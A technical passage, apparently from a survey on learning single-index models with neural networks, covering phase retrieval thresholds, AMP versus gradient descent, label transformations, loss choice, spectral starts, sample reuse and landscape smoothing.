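At some transitions, accuracy jumps. In phase retrieval, AMP's final correlation jumps from about 0.92 to 1 at δ = 1.128. Just above that point, AMP spends many rounds near 0.92 before improving, and the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/√(δ − 1.128). At n = 1,000, random differences between data sets amount to a few per cent, which is enough for AMP to reach a correlation of 1 on one data set and stall near 0.92 on another at the same δ. The hard phase is only 0.128 wide, so an experiment at this size can blur much of it.

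Near a jump, the average correlation is misleading. If half the runs end near 0 and half near 1, the average is about 0.5, although no run ended there. Montanari and Wang plotted the median final correlation with the 30th and 70th percentiles, which makes such a split easier to see. A histogram of the final correlations shows the split directly.

It also helps to do a second set of runs that start close to θ. If these runs stay near θ at a δ where random starts fail, the solution is stable and the difficulty is in finding it. If they drift away, the loss is lower at other weights, and a better starting point won't help for long. Barbier and colleagues make a similar comparison in theory by iterating state evolution from both zero overlap and full overlap. If the two results differ, the one with the higher free entropy gives the optimal error, and the iteration from zero overlap gives AMP's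 error.

### Reading an exponent from simulations

When the gap may grow with the dimension, the experiment has to vary n and d separately. It should measure the average correlation over a grid of n and d values, both evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The contour where the average correlation equals 1/2 gives the required n for each d. If the required n grows as a power of d, this contour is a straight line in a plot of log n against log d, and its slope is the exponent.

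The success curves plotted against δ also show how n grows with d. If n grows in proportion to d, the curves for different dimensions rise at the same δ. If n grows as d^1.5, the midpoint of the curve doubles between d = 1,000 and d = 4,000, and if n grows as d², it quadruples. In the GeLU experiment, the midpoint stayed near 6 over this range. A 10% shift would have changed the estimated exponent by only 0.07, so the data fit proportional growth well.

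A good straight-line fit does not guarantee the right exponent. Suppose a method needs 10d + 0.01d² samples. The local slope is about 1.1 at d = 100, 1.5 at d = 1,000 and 1.9 at d = 10,000, so an experiment around d = 1,000 would suggest an exponent of 1.5, although the exponent is close to 1 for small d and 2 for large d. Fitting the slope separately to the lower and upper halves of the range can reveal such a bend. Comparing contours at several levels of correlation can also reveal it, because they should be parallel once d is large enough. For multi-pass training, the step limit has to grow with d, or the contour will bend upwards because training stops too early rather than because it lacks data.

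### Comparing errors with a general-purpose network

A threshold shows when a method starts to work but not how well it works afterwards. In some problems the error falls smoothly from the first sample, so there is no threshold to measure. In those cases we can compare the network's test error with the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error any method can achieve given knowledge of how the data were generated.

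Barbier and colleagues made such a comparison for the "symmetric door". Their network took inputs of dimension 2,500 and had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the first with ReLU activations and the second with sigmoids. To reduce overfitting, they used dropout after each hidden layer, switching off a random fifth of the neurons at each training step. They trained the network for 1,000 passes through the data with RMSprop, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Two hidden neurons could in principle represent the rule, one for each edge of the door, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the network's poor result.

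In their trials with other settings, adding more layers made no difference, but dropout helped significantly. Longer training improved the fit drastically, and they report that the network seemed to take a long time to leave its starting point, where its predictions were no better than chance. This resembles the slow start of the GeLU neuron, so the measured shortfall depends partly on when training stopped. They tested the network and AMP on only one random data set, so the comparison has no error bars.

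The comparison also somewhat favors AMP. AMP used the exact form of the rule and the fact that every entry of the hidden vector was +1 or −1. The network was not given the second fact, without which perfect recovery is impossible at any finite δ, so we would expect it to learn the rule only approximately. A fairer comparison would use a version of AMP that assumes Gaussian entries, whose error would decrease gradually above 1.36 instead of dropping to zero at 1.566.

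Barbier and colleagues' results for simpler methods show how much prior knowledge of the hidden vector can matter. When the label was the sign of z and only a fifth of the hidden entries were nonzero, logistic regression with a penalty that favours sparse vectors came very close to the optimal error. When the entries were all ±1, AMP predicted perfectly from δ = 1.493, but logistic regression with a tuned penalty did not, because neither the method nor the penalty used the fact that the entries were ±1. Using suitable prior knowledge is not always enough, though. For ReLU labels and a sparse hidden vector, a convex method with a sparsity penalty needed δ of about 1, while AMP needed 0.589.

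### Gradient descent and the Bayes-optimal error

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) makes a more even comparison. The label is the average of m squared projections, where m grows in proportion to d. The network trained by gradient descent has the same form as the target, including its activation and width, and its starting weights come from the same distribution as the target's weights.

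Because each projection is squared, the labels depend on the hidden vectors w₁, …, w_m only through the matrix

S = (1/m) Σₖ wₖwₖᵀ.

When m is at most d, this matrix has about dm − m²/2 free parameters, so the required number of samples is of order d². Without noise, perfect recovery becomes possible when the number of samples is about equal to the number of free parameters, which is 15,000 for d = 200 and m = 100. Maillard and colleagues derived the Bayes-optimal error with the non-rigorous replica method and outlined a route to a full proof. They built a version of AMP that closely matched the formula in simulations at d = 100 and 200, and they found no hard phase.

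Their gradient descent experiments used m = d/2. Without noise, a single run had almost exactly twice the optimal error. Averaging the predictions from 64 random starts on the same data reduced the error to about the optimal value. They tuned the step size separately for each dimension, using 0.07 at d = 100 and 0.2 at d = 200. The single-run results are averages over 32 data sets, but the results for averaged predictions come from only two, so the agreement with the optimum is less certain than the 64 starts might suggest.

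The factor of two would follow if each run ended at a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of S given the data. The true S is also a draw from this distribution. The mean squared distance between two independent draws is twice the variance of the distribution, while the mean squared distance from the posterior mean to the true S is equal to the variance, which is the optimal error. Averaging k runs would give an error of 1 + 1/k times the optimum, or 1.25 times with four runs and 1.02 times with 64. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior in this noiseless problem. They have no proof, and such a result would be surprising because the loss is not convex when m is less than d.

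Comparing thresholds would not have revealed this shortfall. A single run has twice the error of the optimal method, so both reach zero error, meaning perfect recovery, at the same number of samples.

When Maillard and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each projection before squaring it, the averaged predictions were close to optimal only when data were scarce. Above about 0.3d² samples, every random start led to the same function, so averaging changed nothing and the error stayed above the optimum. Adding a penalty on large weights did not close the gap either.

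The same test can help diagnose other networks. If averaging several runs on the same data nearly halves the error, most of the excess comes from arbitrary differences between solutions that fit the data equally well. If all runs give the same predictions and the error is still too high, more random starts won't reduce it. In the noisy experiment, a likely cause is the loss, which treats the labels as exact and so rewards fitting the noise.

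## Changing the labels, the loss or the starting point

Early in training, a network's output barely varies between inputs, so each sample's weight in the gradient depends mostly on its label. In effect, the network starts with a weighted average or a spectral method, whose sample weights T(y) are determined by the loss rather than the problem. Three changes can improve T. Transforming the labels changes it directly, and a different loss changes it through the derivative ℓ′. A spectral start runs a spectral method with a good T before training and uses the result as the initial weight vector.

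When the output f is zero, changing the labels has the same effect as changing the loss. The squared loss ½(f − T(y))² has derivative −T(y) at f = 0, so any loss with ℓ′(y, 0) = −T(y) gives the same first step as the squared loss on labels T(y). The two diverge only after the output has moved from zero.

### Transforming the labels

For y = z³ − 3z, the third Hermite polynomial, three averages show what a transformation can do:

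E[y z] = 0, E[y² (z² − 1)] = 36, E[y³ z] = 324.

The raw label has information exponent 3. Squaring it gives an even function of z with exponent 2, and cubing it gives exponent 1. One-pass SGD on the cubed labels therefore needs a number of samples proportional to d instead of d².

Cubing the labels works because it breaks an exact cancellation in E[y z]. Labels above 2 come only from positive projections, while labels between 0 and 2 come from projections that are negative on average. (For negative labels, the signs are reversed.) The contributions of large and small labels to E[y z] therefore add up to zero. Cubing gives the large labels more weight, which makes the expectation positive.

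Many other functions upset the balance too, and they differ greatly in cost. Consider the average of the inputs with weights T(y), and write c for E[T(y) z]. The squared correlation of this average with θ is

c² / (c² + E[T(y)²]/δ),

so it reaches a correlation of 1/2 at δ = E[T(y)²]/(3c²).

| Weight T(y) | δ for a correlation of 1/2 |
|---|---|
| y³ | 37 |
| 1 if y > 2, otherwise 0 | 2.6 |
| sign of y | 1.7 |
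| 1 if y > 2, −1 if y < −2, otherwise 0 | 1.3 |
| E[z given y] | 0.50 |

All five functions have exponent 1, but y³ needs about 74 times as many samples as the best weight. The mean of y⁶ is 11.6 million, mostly because of a few very large labels, and these labels dominate the noise in the average. At d = 10,000, the best weight needs 5,000 samples and a plain average with cubed labels needs about 370,000, which is still far fewer than the number one-pass SGD needs on raw labels, which is on the order of 100 million.

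Replacing y with sign(y) makes c negative, because the small labels now outweigh the large ones, so the average points towards −θ. In a network, a negative second-layer weight corrects this. A single neuron with a fixed positive output weight would have to be trained on −sign(y).

The transformation is needed only to find the direction. A network trained on y³ to the end will predict y³, so training can switch back to the raw labels once the weights correlate with θ. The rest of training needs only order d samples, whatever the information exponent. Reusing samples can transform the labels implicitly, even with an unchanged loss. According to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), the label passes through σ′ in the second gradient step on the same data.

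### Choosing a transformation for an unknown link

The best weights depend on the link function, which is usually unknown in practice. Getting the right exponent is much easier, because T only has to have some correlation with ζ_s(y), the first nonzero conditional Hermite moment, and almost any nonlinear function does. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests random nonlinearities when the link is unknown. Chen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can reach the d^(s/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when the link is unknown. Label transformation, which they credit to Chen and Meka (2020), is a special case of their gradient method.

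The constant depends on how well T matches ζ_s. For s = 1, the number of samples grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between T(y) and E[z | y]. For y³ it is only 0.12, which accounts for the factor of 74. It is therefore worth trying several candidates and comparing them on held-out data:

1. Split the samples into two parts.
2. For each candidate T, compute an estimate ŵ from the first part, using both the weighted average and the leading eigenvector of D.
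3. On the second part, compute u = ŵ·x for every sample and group the samples by label.
4. Keep the candidate for which the mean of u or of u² varies most between groups, relative to its standard error.

If ŵ has no correlation with θ, u is standard Gaussian and independent of the label, so every group has mean 0 and mean square 1. The test needs few samples because it concerns one scalar variable. In the cubic example, labels above 2 come from projections that average 2.37. An estimate with correlation 1/2 would shift the mean of u in that group to about 1.2. About 23 of 1,000 held-out samples belong to the group, but the standard error of their mean is about 0.2, so the shift is easy to see.

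Good candidates are bounded, and step functions are the simplest. If we divide the labels of phase retrieval into quartiles and give each quartile one weight, the best four weights give a spectral threshold of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for the ideal function. We can also use the held-out test to help find these weights. Once ŵ has some correlation with θ, the mean of u² − 1 in each quartile is proportional to the mean of m(y) − 1 there, and the optimal weights are a function of the mean of m(y) − 1.

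The raw label should remain a candidate, since transforming the labels can also make the problem harder. For y = z, squaring the labels turns an easy problem with exponent 1 into phase retrieval.

### The loss as implicit preprocessing

In phase retrieval both exponents are 2, so a better function of the label can only improve the constant. The effect of the loss on that constant is easiest to calculate for a neuron whose activation is flat and quadratic at zero and whose weights start tiny. As in the earlier example, training then amounts to power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the leading eigenvector dominates. The matrix has the same eigenvectors as D with T(y) = −ℓ′(y, 0), so the loss determines the preprocessing function.

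The squared loss gives T(y) = y, the unbounded choice that fails at any fixed δ once d is large enough. It can also fail at ordinary sizes. With d = 4,000 and δ = 6, the largest of the 24,000 labels is typically about 17, and its sample contributes an eigenvalue of roughly 17/6 ≈ 2.8, while the eigenvalue for θ has an expected value of 3. The neuron is therefore about as likely to align with one training input as with θ.

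This argument applies only to the escape from tiny weights. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues started from weights of normal size with a similar loss, (v² − z²)², and their simulations did find θ at fixed δ. The neuron probably fits the largest labels first, which removes their influence on the downward curvature.

The Huber loss limits the influence of large labels. With parameter M, the point at which it changes from quadratic to linear, it gives T(y) = min(y, M). The threshold of about 2.1 found earlier is for M = 1. The same calculation with other values of M shows how much the choice matters:

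| Huber parameter M | Threshold from tiny weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.96 |

Raising M from 1 to 4 removes most of the gap to 0.5. A small M gives the same weight to every label above it, ignoring the size of the projection, while a large M brings back the problem of the squared loss. Montanari and Wang used M = 1 in all their phase retrieval experiments, so raising M alone might have lowered their thresholds considerably. The table does not prove this, because their neurons started from unit vectors, where the projection v also affects the weights.

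Subtracting the mean weight also helps. The mean of min(y, 1) is 0.52, and using min(y, 1) − 0.52 as the weight lowers the threshold from 2.1 to about 1.1. Small labels then receive negative weights, as in the optimal method. In a network, this corresponds to clipping the labels at 1, subtracting their mean and training on the squared loss.

To reach the threshold of 1/2, training needs a loss that reproduces the optimal preprocessing function. One such loss is the squared loss on labels transformed by Mondelli and Montanari's bounded version of that function. When the weights start tiny, gradient descent on this loss is power iteration on the optimal matrix, so it achieves weak recovery at every δ above 1/2. Montanari and Wang mention a similar construction for a linear predictor, which also imitates the ideal spectral method.

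For the near-quadratic activation with M = 1, starting from tiny weights instead of a unit vector lowers the predicted threshold from 3.6 to 2.1. The escape takes longer, because the weights have to grow from almost nothing. This change doesn't work with GeLU, whose slope at zero is 1/2, so the first gradient contains an average of the inputs themselves. In phase retrieval that average is pure noise, and it pushes the weights away from zero before the curvature can have an effect.

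### Losses that escape the limits of correlational queries

When the information exponent exceeds the generative exponent, a different loss can lower the power of d, not just the constant. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows when this happens for inputs with independent coordinates and labels that depend on only a few of them. The task is to find those few coordinates.

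In their model, a learner may ask for the gradient of a chosen loss with respect to any model, and receives it with a bounded error. The label enters such a gradient only through the derivative of the loss at the current output u. The available functions of the label are therefore

T(y) = ∂ℓ(u, y)/∂u, for every possible output u.

A set of relevant coordinates is detectable if one of these functions, multiplied by a zero-mean function of each coordinate in the set, has a nonzero average. For the squared loss, T(y) is u − y, which is the raw label up to a sign and a constant, so the limits on correlational queries apply. For the absolute loss |u − y|, T(y) is the sign of u − y. By varying u, a learner can compare the labels with any cut-off, and differences between cut-offs can isolate any range of labels. A learner using the absolute loss can therefore detect everything that is detectable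 with unrestricted statistical queries. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro proved the same for the exponential loss.

One of their examples has four relevant coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1, and a label that is the sum of their four triple products. The label equals the product of all four coordinates times their sum, so it takes five values:

| Label | Probability | Mean of each relevant coordinate |
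|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/16 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 6/16 | 0 |
| −2 | 4/16 | 1/2 |
| −4 | 1/16 | −1 |

The average of the label times one coordinate is 4/16 + 4/16 − 4/16 − 4/16 = 0, the same cancellation as in the cubic example. With the squared loss, the learner therefore has to find three coordinates at once, which takes about d³ queries. With the absolute loss at u = 0, the weight is the sign of the label, up to an overall sign, and the average of the weight times each relevant coordinate is −1/8. The learner can then detect each coordinate separately, so about d queries are enough.

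The absolute loss can also make learning in stages unnecessary. To learn the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with the squared loss, a learner needs about d queries if each can depend on earlier answers, but about d⁴ if it must fix them all in advance. With the absolute loss, it needs about d in both cases. Fixing the queries in advance corresponds roughly to taking a single gradient step, so one step on the absolute loss could reveal all four coordinates.

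When labels take only two values, as in parity, changing the loss helps no more than transforming the labels, because every function of such a label y has the form a + by.

The theory differs from actual training in assuming worst-case errors, which are harsher than sampling noise, and in allowing gradients of arbitrary models, not just those reached in one training run. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) reduces the first mismatch for correlational queries by using a variant with random errors. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro address the second by analyzing one-pass SGD on a wide two-layer network with inputs of ±1. The network learns within order d steps if the leap is 1, meaning that the chosen loss reveals at most one new coordinate at a time. If the leap is larger, the network is still stuck near a saddle point after that many steps.

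Their theorems concern coordinates rather than arbitrary directions under Gaussian inputs, but the same calculation is easy for y = z³ − 3z. When the network's output is zero, the absolute loss weights each input by the sign of its label, and the product of that sign and z averages −0.44. The Huber loss with M = 1 clips the labels at ±1, and the product of the clipped label and z averages about −0.42. Both losses lower the exponent from 3 to 1 in the first step, provided that the activation has a nonzero slope at zero. For this link function, switching from squared to Huber loss, even if only for robustness, may reduce the sample requirement from d² to d.

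### Starting from a spectral estimate

A spectral start finds the direction without relying on the loss. It computes the leading eigenvector of D with the optimal preprocessing function, sets the neuron's weight vector to it, and then trains as usual. With this start, Montanari and Wang's GeLU neuron succeeded at a sample ratio of roughly δ = 1.2 instead of its usual 6.

How much of the improvement belongs to training is a separate matter. The formula of Luo and colleagues gives the correlation of the spectral estimate before training starts:

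| δ | Correlation of the spectral estimate with θ |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.99 |

At δ = 1.2, the neuron meets the experiment's success criterion, a correlation of 1/2, before training, so the success curve mainly shows whether training preserves the initial estimate. At δ = 6, where a random start first succeeds, the initial estimate is already almost perfect. To measure what training adds, an experiment should report the correlation before and after it, or use a stricter criterion such as 0.9.

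Whether the hybrid counts as the network learning depends on the purpose. Someone who needs an accurate predictor has no reason to object, since the spectral step takes little compute and the network still has to learn the link function, which the eigenvector does not contain. But the hybrid can't show whether gradient descent discovers hidden structure by itself, because a separate algorithm found the structure. For that purpose, the hybrid's threshold should be reported alongside the threshold from a random start, not instead of it.

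However, there is no sharp boundary between training a network and computing a spectral estimate. Gradient descent from tiny weights on the optimal loss performs the same multiplications as the power iteration that computes the spectral estimate, so it would be odd to call only one of them learning. It is more useful to distinguish methods by what the designer had to know. Both of these require m(y), and therefore knowledge of the link function and the noise. A random start with a standard loss requires neither. Label transformation with a held-out test is in between, since it gets the information it needs from the data.

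When there are several hidden directions, a sensible spectral initialization starts different neurons at different combinations of the leading eigenvectors and starts some neurons at random. The spectral estimate contains only the directions whose eigenvalues lie outside the bulk of the spectrum, so the randomly initialized neurons can still learn the others.

### Inputs that are not isotropic

All these weights assume inputs with the same variance in every direction. If the inputs instead have covariance matrix Σ, the expected value of D is E[T(y)] Σ plus a term for the hidden direction. A direction of large variance can then have the largest eigenvalue even if it is unrelated to the label.

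With T(y) = min(y, 1) in phase retrieval, a direction of variance one that is unrelated to the label has an expected eigenvalue of 0.52, while the eigenvalue for θ is 0.91. An irrelevant direction therefore has a larger eigenvalue than θ if its variance exceeds 0.91/0.52, or about 1.8, even with unlimited data. Subtracting the mean of T removes this bias from the expected matrix, but the high-variance direction still contributes more noise.

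Whitening removes the cause by replacing each input x with Σ^(−1/2) x, which has variance one in every direction. The label then depends on the whitened input through the direction Σ^(1/2) θ, so we estimate that direction, multiply by Σ^(−1/2) and rescale to recover θ. The weighted average, which points towards Σθ in the original coordinates, needs the same correction. Scaling each coordinate to unit variance is not enough if the coordinates are correlated.

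Σ is usually unknown, and estimating it from the same n inputs can increase the number of samples needed. Whitening with the sample covariance requires n to be at least d, which rules out sample ratios between 0.5 and 1. It also makes the columns of the data matrix exactly perpendicular and equally long. For such matrices, weak recovery in real phase retrieval starts at a sample ratio of 1.5 instead of 0.5, according to the thresholds that Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues collected. If the original inputs were already isotropic, a method that keeps only the whitened inputs therefore needs three times as many samples as one that uses the originals.

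Unlabelled inputs avoid this problem, because estimating Σ requires no labels. With 100 unlabelled inputs per dimension, the variances after whitening are within about 25% of one in every direction. If the coordinates are known to be uncorrelated, only d variances need to be estimated, and the labelled inputs are enough. With 2,000 labelled inputs, each variance has an error of about 3%.

Many pipelines also normalize every input to length one. This is harmless for phase retrieval, since the length of a Gaussian input is nearly constant and carries no information about θ. For generative exponents s above 2, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues found that normalizing unexpectedly raises the best running time from about d^(s/2+1) to d^s, although the best sample requirement remains at order d^(s/2). For s = 4 and d = 1,000, the running time increases by a factor of about 1,000.

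The partial-trace estimator shows why normalizing the inputs makes estimation harder. For s = 4, it weights each sample by how much |x|² differs from its average, and normalization sets that difference to zero. A spectral method can still use the directions of the inputs, but their signal is weaker, and the method needs order d³ samples instead of d². Without the lengths, a method that needs only order d² samples requires a larger tensor and more computation. The simplest remedy is to store each input's length before normalizing and let T depend on both the label and the length.

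Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues extended the theory to every input distribution that looks the same from all directions, whatever its distribution of lengths. In this wider setting, the method that needs the fewest samples need not be the fastest. They constructed a family of problems, indexed by an integer k, in which the method with the fewest samples needs about d^(5k) samples and d^(10k) time, while the fastest needs about d^(6k) samples but only d^(8k) time. For Gaussian inputs, the same spectral method is best on both counts.

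### The wrong transformation under noise

The optimal weights for noiseless labels can work poorly for noisy ones. Suppose each label indicates whether |z| exceeds its median. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the best weights for the upper and lower halves change from 0.46 and −6.0 to 0.30 and −0.75, because a label in the lower half becomes much weaker evidence that the projection was small.

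| Labels flipped | Best weights for that noise | Weights for noiseless labels | Weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 2.13 | 2.27 | 2.56 |
| 25% | 5.4 | 8.3 | 6.1 |

The entries are spectral thresholds. At 10% noise, the noiseless weights need only slightly more samples than the best weights. At 25% noise, they need 50% more, and the crude choice of 1 and −1 does better. When the noise level is uncertain, it is therefore safer to overestimate it somewhat.

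In phase retrieval with additive noise, the noiseless formula can fail completely. The denominator of Mondelli and Montanari's bounded function is y + √(2δ) − 1, which is zero at y = −0.095 when δ = 0.6. Noiseless labels are never negative, so they never reach this value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 regularly produces labels close to it, and a single such label can receive a weight large enough to determine the leading eigenvector. Replacing negative labels with zero keeps the weights bounded, but it is better to recompute m(y) by simulation with the noise included.

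Outliers do the most harm to transformations that grow quickly. In the cubic example, if 1% of the labels are replaced by +50 or −50 at random, the average with weights y³ needs δ of about 540 to reach a correlation of 1/2, up from 37. With weights of 1 for labels above 2 and −1 for labels below −2, the required δ rises only from 1.3 to 1.6.

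## Changing the training procedure

A network can overcome the limits of its raw labels without a new loss or spectral initialization. One way is to train on each sample twice in a row, so that the second gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label. Averaging gradients over many slightly different weight vectors also helps, because it removes much of the noise that slows one-pass SGD.

### Why a second step on the same sample helps

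Consider a neuron with weight vector w and projection v = w·x, trained on the correlation loss. A first step of size η on the sample (x, y) adds η y σ′(v) x to w. This changes the sample's own projection to

v + η|x|² y σ′(v).

Since |x|² is close to d, the shift is about κ y σ′(v), where κ = ηd. The projection of any other sample moves only about 1/√d as much, because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular. A second gradient on the same sample is then proportional to

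y σ′(v + κ y σ′(v)) x.

The label now appears inside σ′ as well as in front of it. For small κ, the factor multiplying x is

y σ′(v) + κ y² σ″(v) σ′(v) + ½ κ² y³ σ‴(v) σ′(v)² + …

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which uses only the raw label y. The later terms contain y², y³ and higher powers. For y = z³ − 3z, squaring the label lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, and cubing the label lowers it to 1.

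We can calculate the size of the effect for a ReLU neuron, whose slope is 1 for positive projections and 0 for negative ones. If v is positive and the label is below −v/κ, the first step makes the projection negative, so the second gradient is zero. The second gradients therefore leave out many of the most negative labels, which disrupts the cancellation that makes E[yz] zero.

Suppose we start from a random weight vector, compute this second gradient separately for each sample, and average the results, leaving out the component along the starting vector. Numerical integration for y = z³ − 3z gives the sample ratio at which the average has a correlation of 1/2 with θ, ignoring sign:

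| κ | δ for a correlation of 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 1 | 900 |

In every row the number of samples is proportional to d, while one-pass SGD on the raw labels needs order d². But the step size κ matters a great deal. The first step removes hardly any samples when κ is very small, but when κ is large it removes nearly all the negative labels, and the positive ones cancel among themselves. Even the best κ needs about 76 times as many samples as the ideal label weights, which reach the same correlation at δ = 0.50.

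### Learning polynomials from about d samples

Dandi and colleagues used this effect in 2024 to show that two gradient steps on the same batch can achieve weak recovery with order d samples, even for some link functions with an information exponent above 2. They assumed that the second step lowers the exponent to 1. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* points out that they verified this assumption for only a few examples, and that weak recovery does not guarantee a small test error.

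That paper, by Lee, Oko and colleagues, covers every polynomial link function of a single projection. Its central lemma is that some power of the label always has an information exponent of at most 2, and of exactly 1 unless the polynomial is even. The polynomial's degree alone determines an upper bound on the power required. If the activation is a polynomial of high enough degree, the expansion above contains every power that might be needed, so the designer has to know only the link function's degree.

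The resulting algorithm draws a fresh batch every two steps and achieves weak recovery with d samples times a power of log d. Reaching a correlation of 1 − ε takes about d/ε² more samples, up to logarithmic factors. Training the second layer on new data then fits the link function. The constant factor grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. Arnaboldi and colleagues independently obtained a similar rate for weak recovery at about the same time.

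For link functions with a generative exponent s of 3 or more, which no polynomial has, the same procedure needs about d^(s−1) samples. This is the one-pass rate with s in place of q, and it is still well above the d^(s/2) samples that the best known algorithms need.

Rescaling the weights after each noisy step reduces their correlation with θ by an amount proportional to η², where η is the step size. In one-pass SGD, a smaller step is enough to limit this reduction. With reuse, however, the useful term may be the one containing y³, whose gain is proportional to η³, so a smaller step shrinks the gain faster than it shrinks the reduction. The proof therefore needs an unusual modification, in which the algorithm keeps η close to 1/d but moves the weights only a small fraction of the way from their old values to their new ones. This multiplies the gain by that fraction and the reduction by its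 square.

A simulation in the same paper trained a more ordinary network, with 1,024 ReLU neurons and the squared loss, to learn z³ − 3z. After 16,384 steps on one fixed data set, gradient descent reached a low test error with n roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD with batches of eight did not achieve even weak recovery, despite using more than order d² samples. The theorem does not cover this multi-pass training, but the result suggests that reusing data helps even without the special algorithm.

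### How the learning rate decides which exponent applies

The ReLU calculation gave poor results for small κ. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) worked out how this affects the power of d. They used step size η for the first step and γ for the second, and found that only η can change which exponent governs training.

Let p_i be the information exponent of yⁱ. With the best choice of γ, and κ = ηd no larger than a constant, the number of samples needed for weak recovery is the smallest of

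d^(p_i − 1) / κ^(2(i−1)), for i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where d replaces the numerator if p_i is 1. The result holds up to logarithms, and Tsiolis and colleagues proved that fewer samples are not enough for this algorithm. It assumes a polynomial activation whose coefficients have suitable signs.

For y = z³ − 3z, the first two terms are d² and d/κ², and the third is never smaller than the second. Reusing samples therefore starts to help when κ exceeds 1/√d. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 100 million samples if κ is 0.01 or less, 1 million if κ is 0.1, and 10,000 if κ is about 1. Reusing every sample with a very small learning rate could therefore give no improvement over one-pass training.

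Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to obtain y² without taking two steps on the first layer. Their alternating SGD first updates the neuron's output weight a, using the current sample, to a + η y σ(v). It then uses the new output weight in the gradient for the first layer:

y (a + η y σ(v)) σ′(v) x.

The product contains y², so the method helps whenever squaring the label lowers its information exponent. For z³ − 3z, the number of samples needed falls from d² to d/η² once η exceeds 1/√d. In a simulation with one neuron at d = 50, the number needed to reach a correlation of 1/2 was flat for small η and then fell roughly as 1/η², as the theory predicts.

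### Many passes over the same data

Ordinary training makes many passes over a data set, and small shifts in a sample's projection can add up. The limits that Tsiolis and colleagues derived apply to algorithms that take a fixed number of steps on each sample and then discard it. They note that the best known guarantees for gradient flow, which trains on the whole data set in infinitesimal steps, still depend on the information exponent. But those guarantees are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so gradient flow may succeed with fewer.

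Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, derived the exact behavior of multi-pass SGD when n is proportional to d. Their equations have the same form as the recursion for full-batch gradient descent that predicts δ_NN, but the memory term, which sums the earlier shifts in a training sample's own projection, depends on the random times at which SGD visits that sample.

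Two limits of these equations help separate the effect of reusing samples from the effect of step size. As the learning rate tends to zero, SGD turns into gradient flow, but the memory term remains. As n/d tends to infinity, with the number of steps held proportional to d, training rarely returns to a sample, so the memory term disappears and the equations reduce to the known ones for one-pass SGD. Fan and Wang compared the equations near the start of training and concluded that the generative exponent determines whether multi-pass SGD can learn θ from order d samples. Small steps therefore do not necessarily remove the benefit of reuse, provided training visits each sample often enough.

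The equations also imply that, when the batch is a vanishing fraction of the data, SGD's behavior over a given number of passes depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Doubling both should therefore change little, which is useful when comparing experiments. Fan and Wang's simulations showed that, at ordinary learning rates, SGD and gradient flow can end in minima with different test errors.

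Their theorem covers a fixed number of passes as d grows. A fixed number can be enough when s = 1, but learning a hard direction takes a number of passes that grows with log d, so the theorem does not give SGD's threshold for phase retrieval.

### Averaging gradients over perturbed weights

Reusing samples changes which function of the label the updates use, but it leaves a second inefficiency. One-pass SGD needs d^(q−1) samples, while the best correlational methods need only d^(q/2). Landscape smoothing removes this excess by replacing the gradient at w with the average gradient at many points around w.

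The case q = 3 shows why this works. Let the link function and the activation both be z³ − 3z, so that one sample contributes 3y(v² − 1)x to the update. Now average this expression over all unit vectors w, keeping the sample fixed. The mean of v² = (w·x)² is |x|²/d, so the contribution becomes

3y (|x|²/d − 1) x.

The factor v² − 1 typically has size √2, but |x|²/d − 1 has size only √(2/d), because the length of a Gaussian input is almost constant. Averaging therefore reduces the noise by a factor of √d. The signal is the expected component along θ, which equals 18m² at a point whose correlation with θ is m. Since m² averages 1/d over the sphere, averaging leaves the signal at its typical size.

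With a million samples at d = 10,000, the averaged gradient has a correlation of about 0.17 with θ, compared with about 0.002 for the gradient at one random point, which is worse than the 0.01 of a random vector. The averaged gradient is nearly the same as the partial-trace estimator for s = 3, so gradient descent with smoothing approximates that estimator.

Averaging over the whole sphere fails when the exponent is even, because the signal at w is then proportional to an odd power of m and the contributions of w and −w cancel. The perturbed vectors therefore have to keep some of the current direction. The smoothing method of Damian, Nichani and colleagues does this, but it requires knowing the link function and uses only correlations with the raw label.

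### Combining label transformation with smoothing

Chen and colleagues combined smoothing with a transformed label, which replaces q by s in the rate. Their network has a number of neurons proportional to log d, and its output weights are small, equal and fixed throughout. Training starts from random unit vectors and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a fresh batch of n samples.
2. Make L perturbed copies of each neuron's weight vector. Each copy is γ times the current vector plus a random unit vector, rescaled to length one.
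3. For every sample and copy, compute the gradient T(y)σ′(w·x)x, where T comes from a modified loss.
4. Average the gradients over samples and copies, and subtract a term that points along the copies themselves and contains no information about θ.
5. Rescale the average to length one, multiply it by a step size above 2, add it to the neuron's weight vector, and rescale the result to length one.

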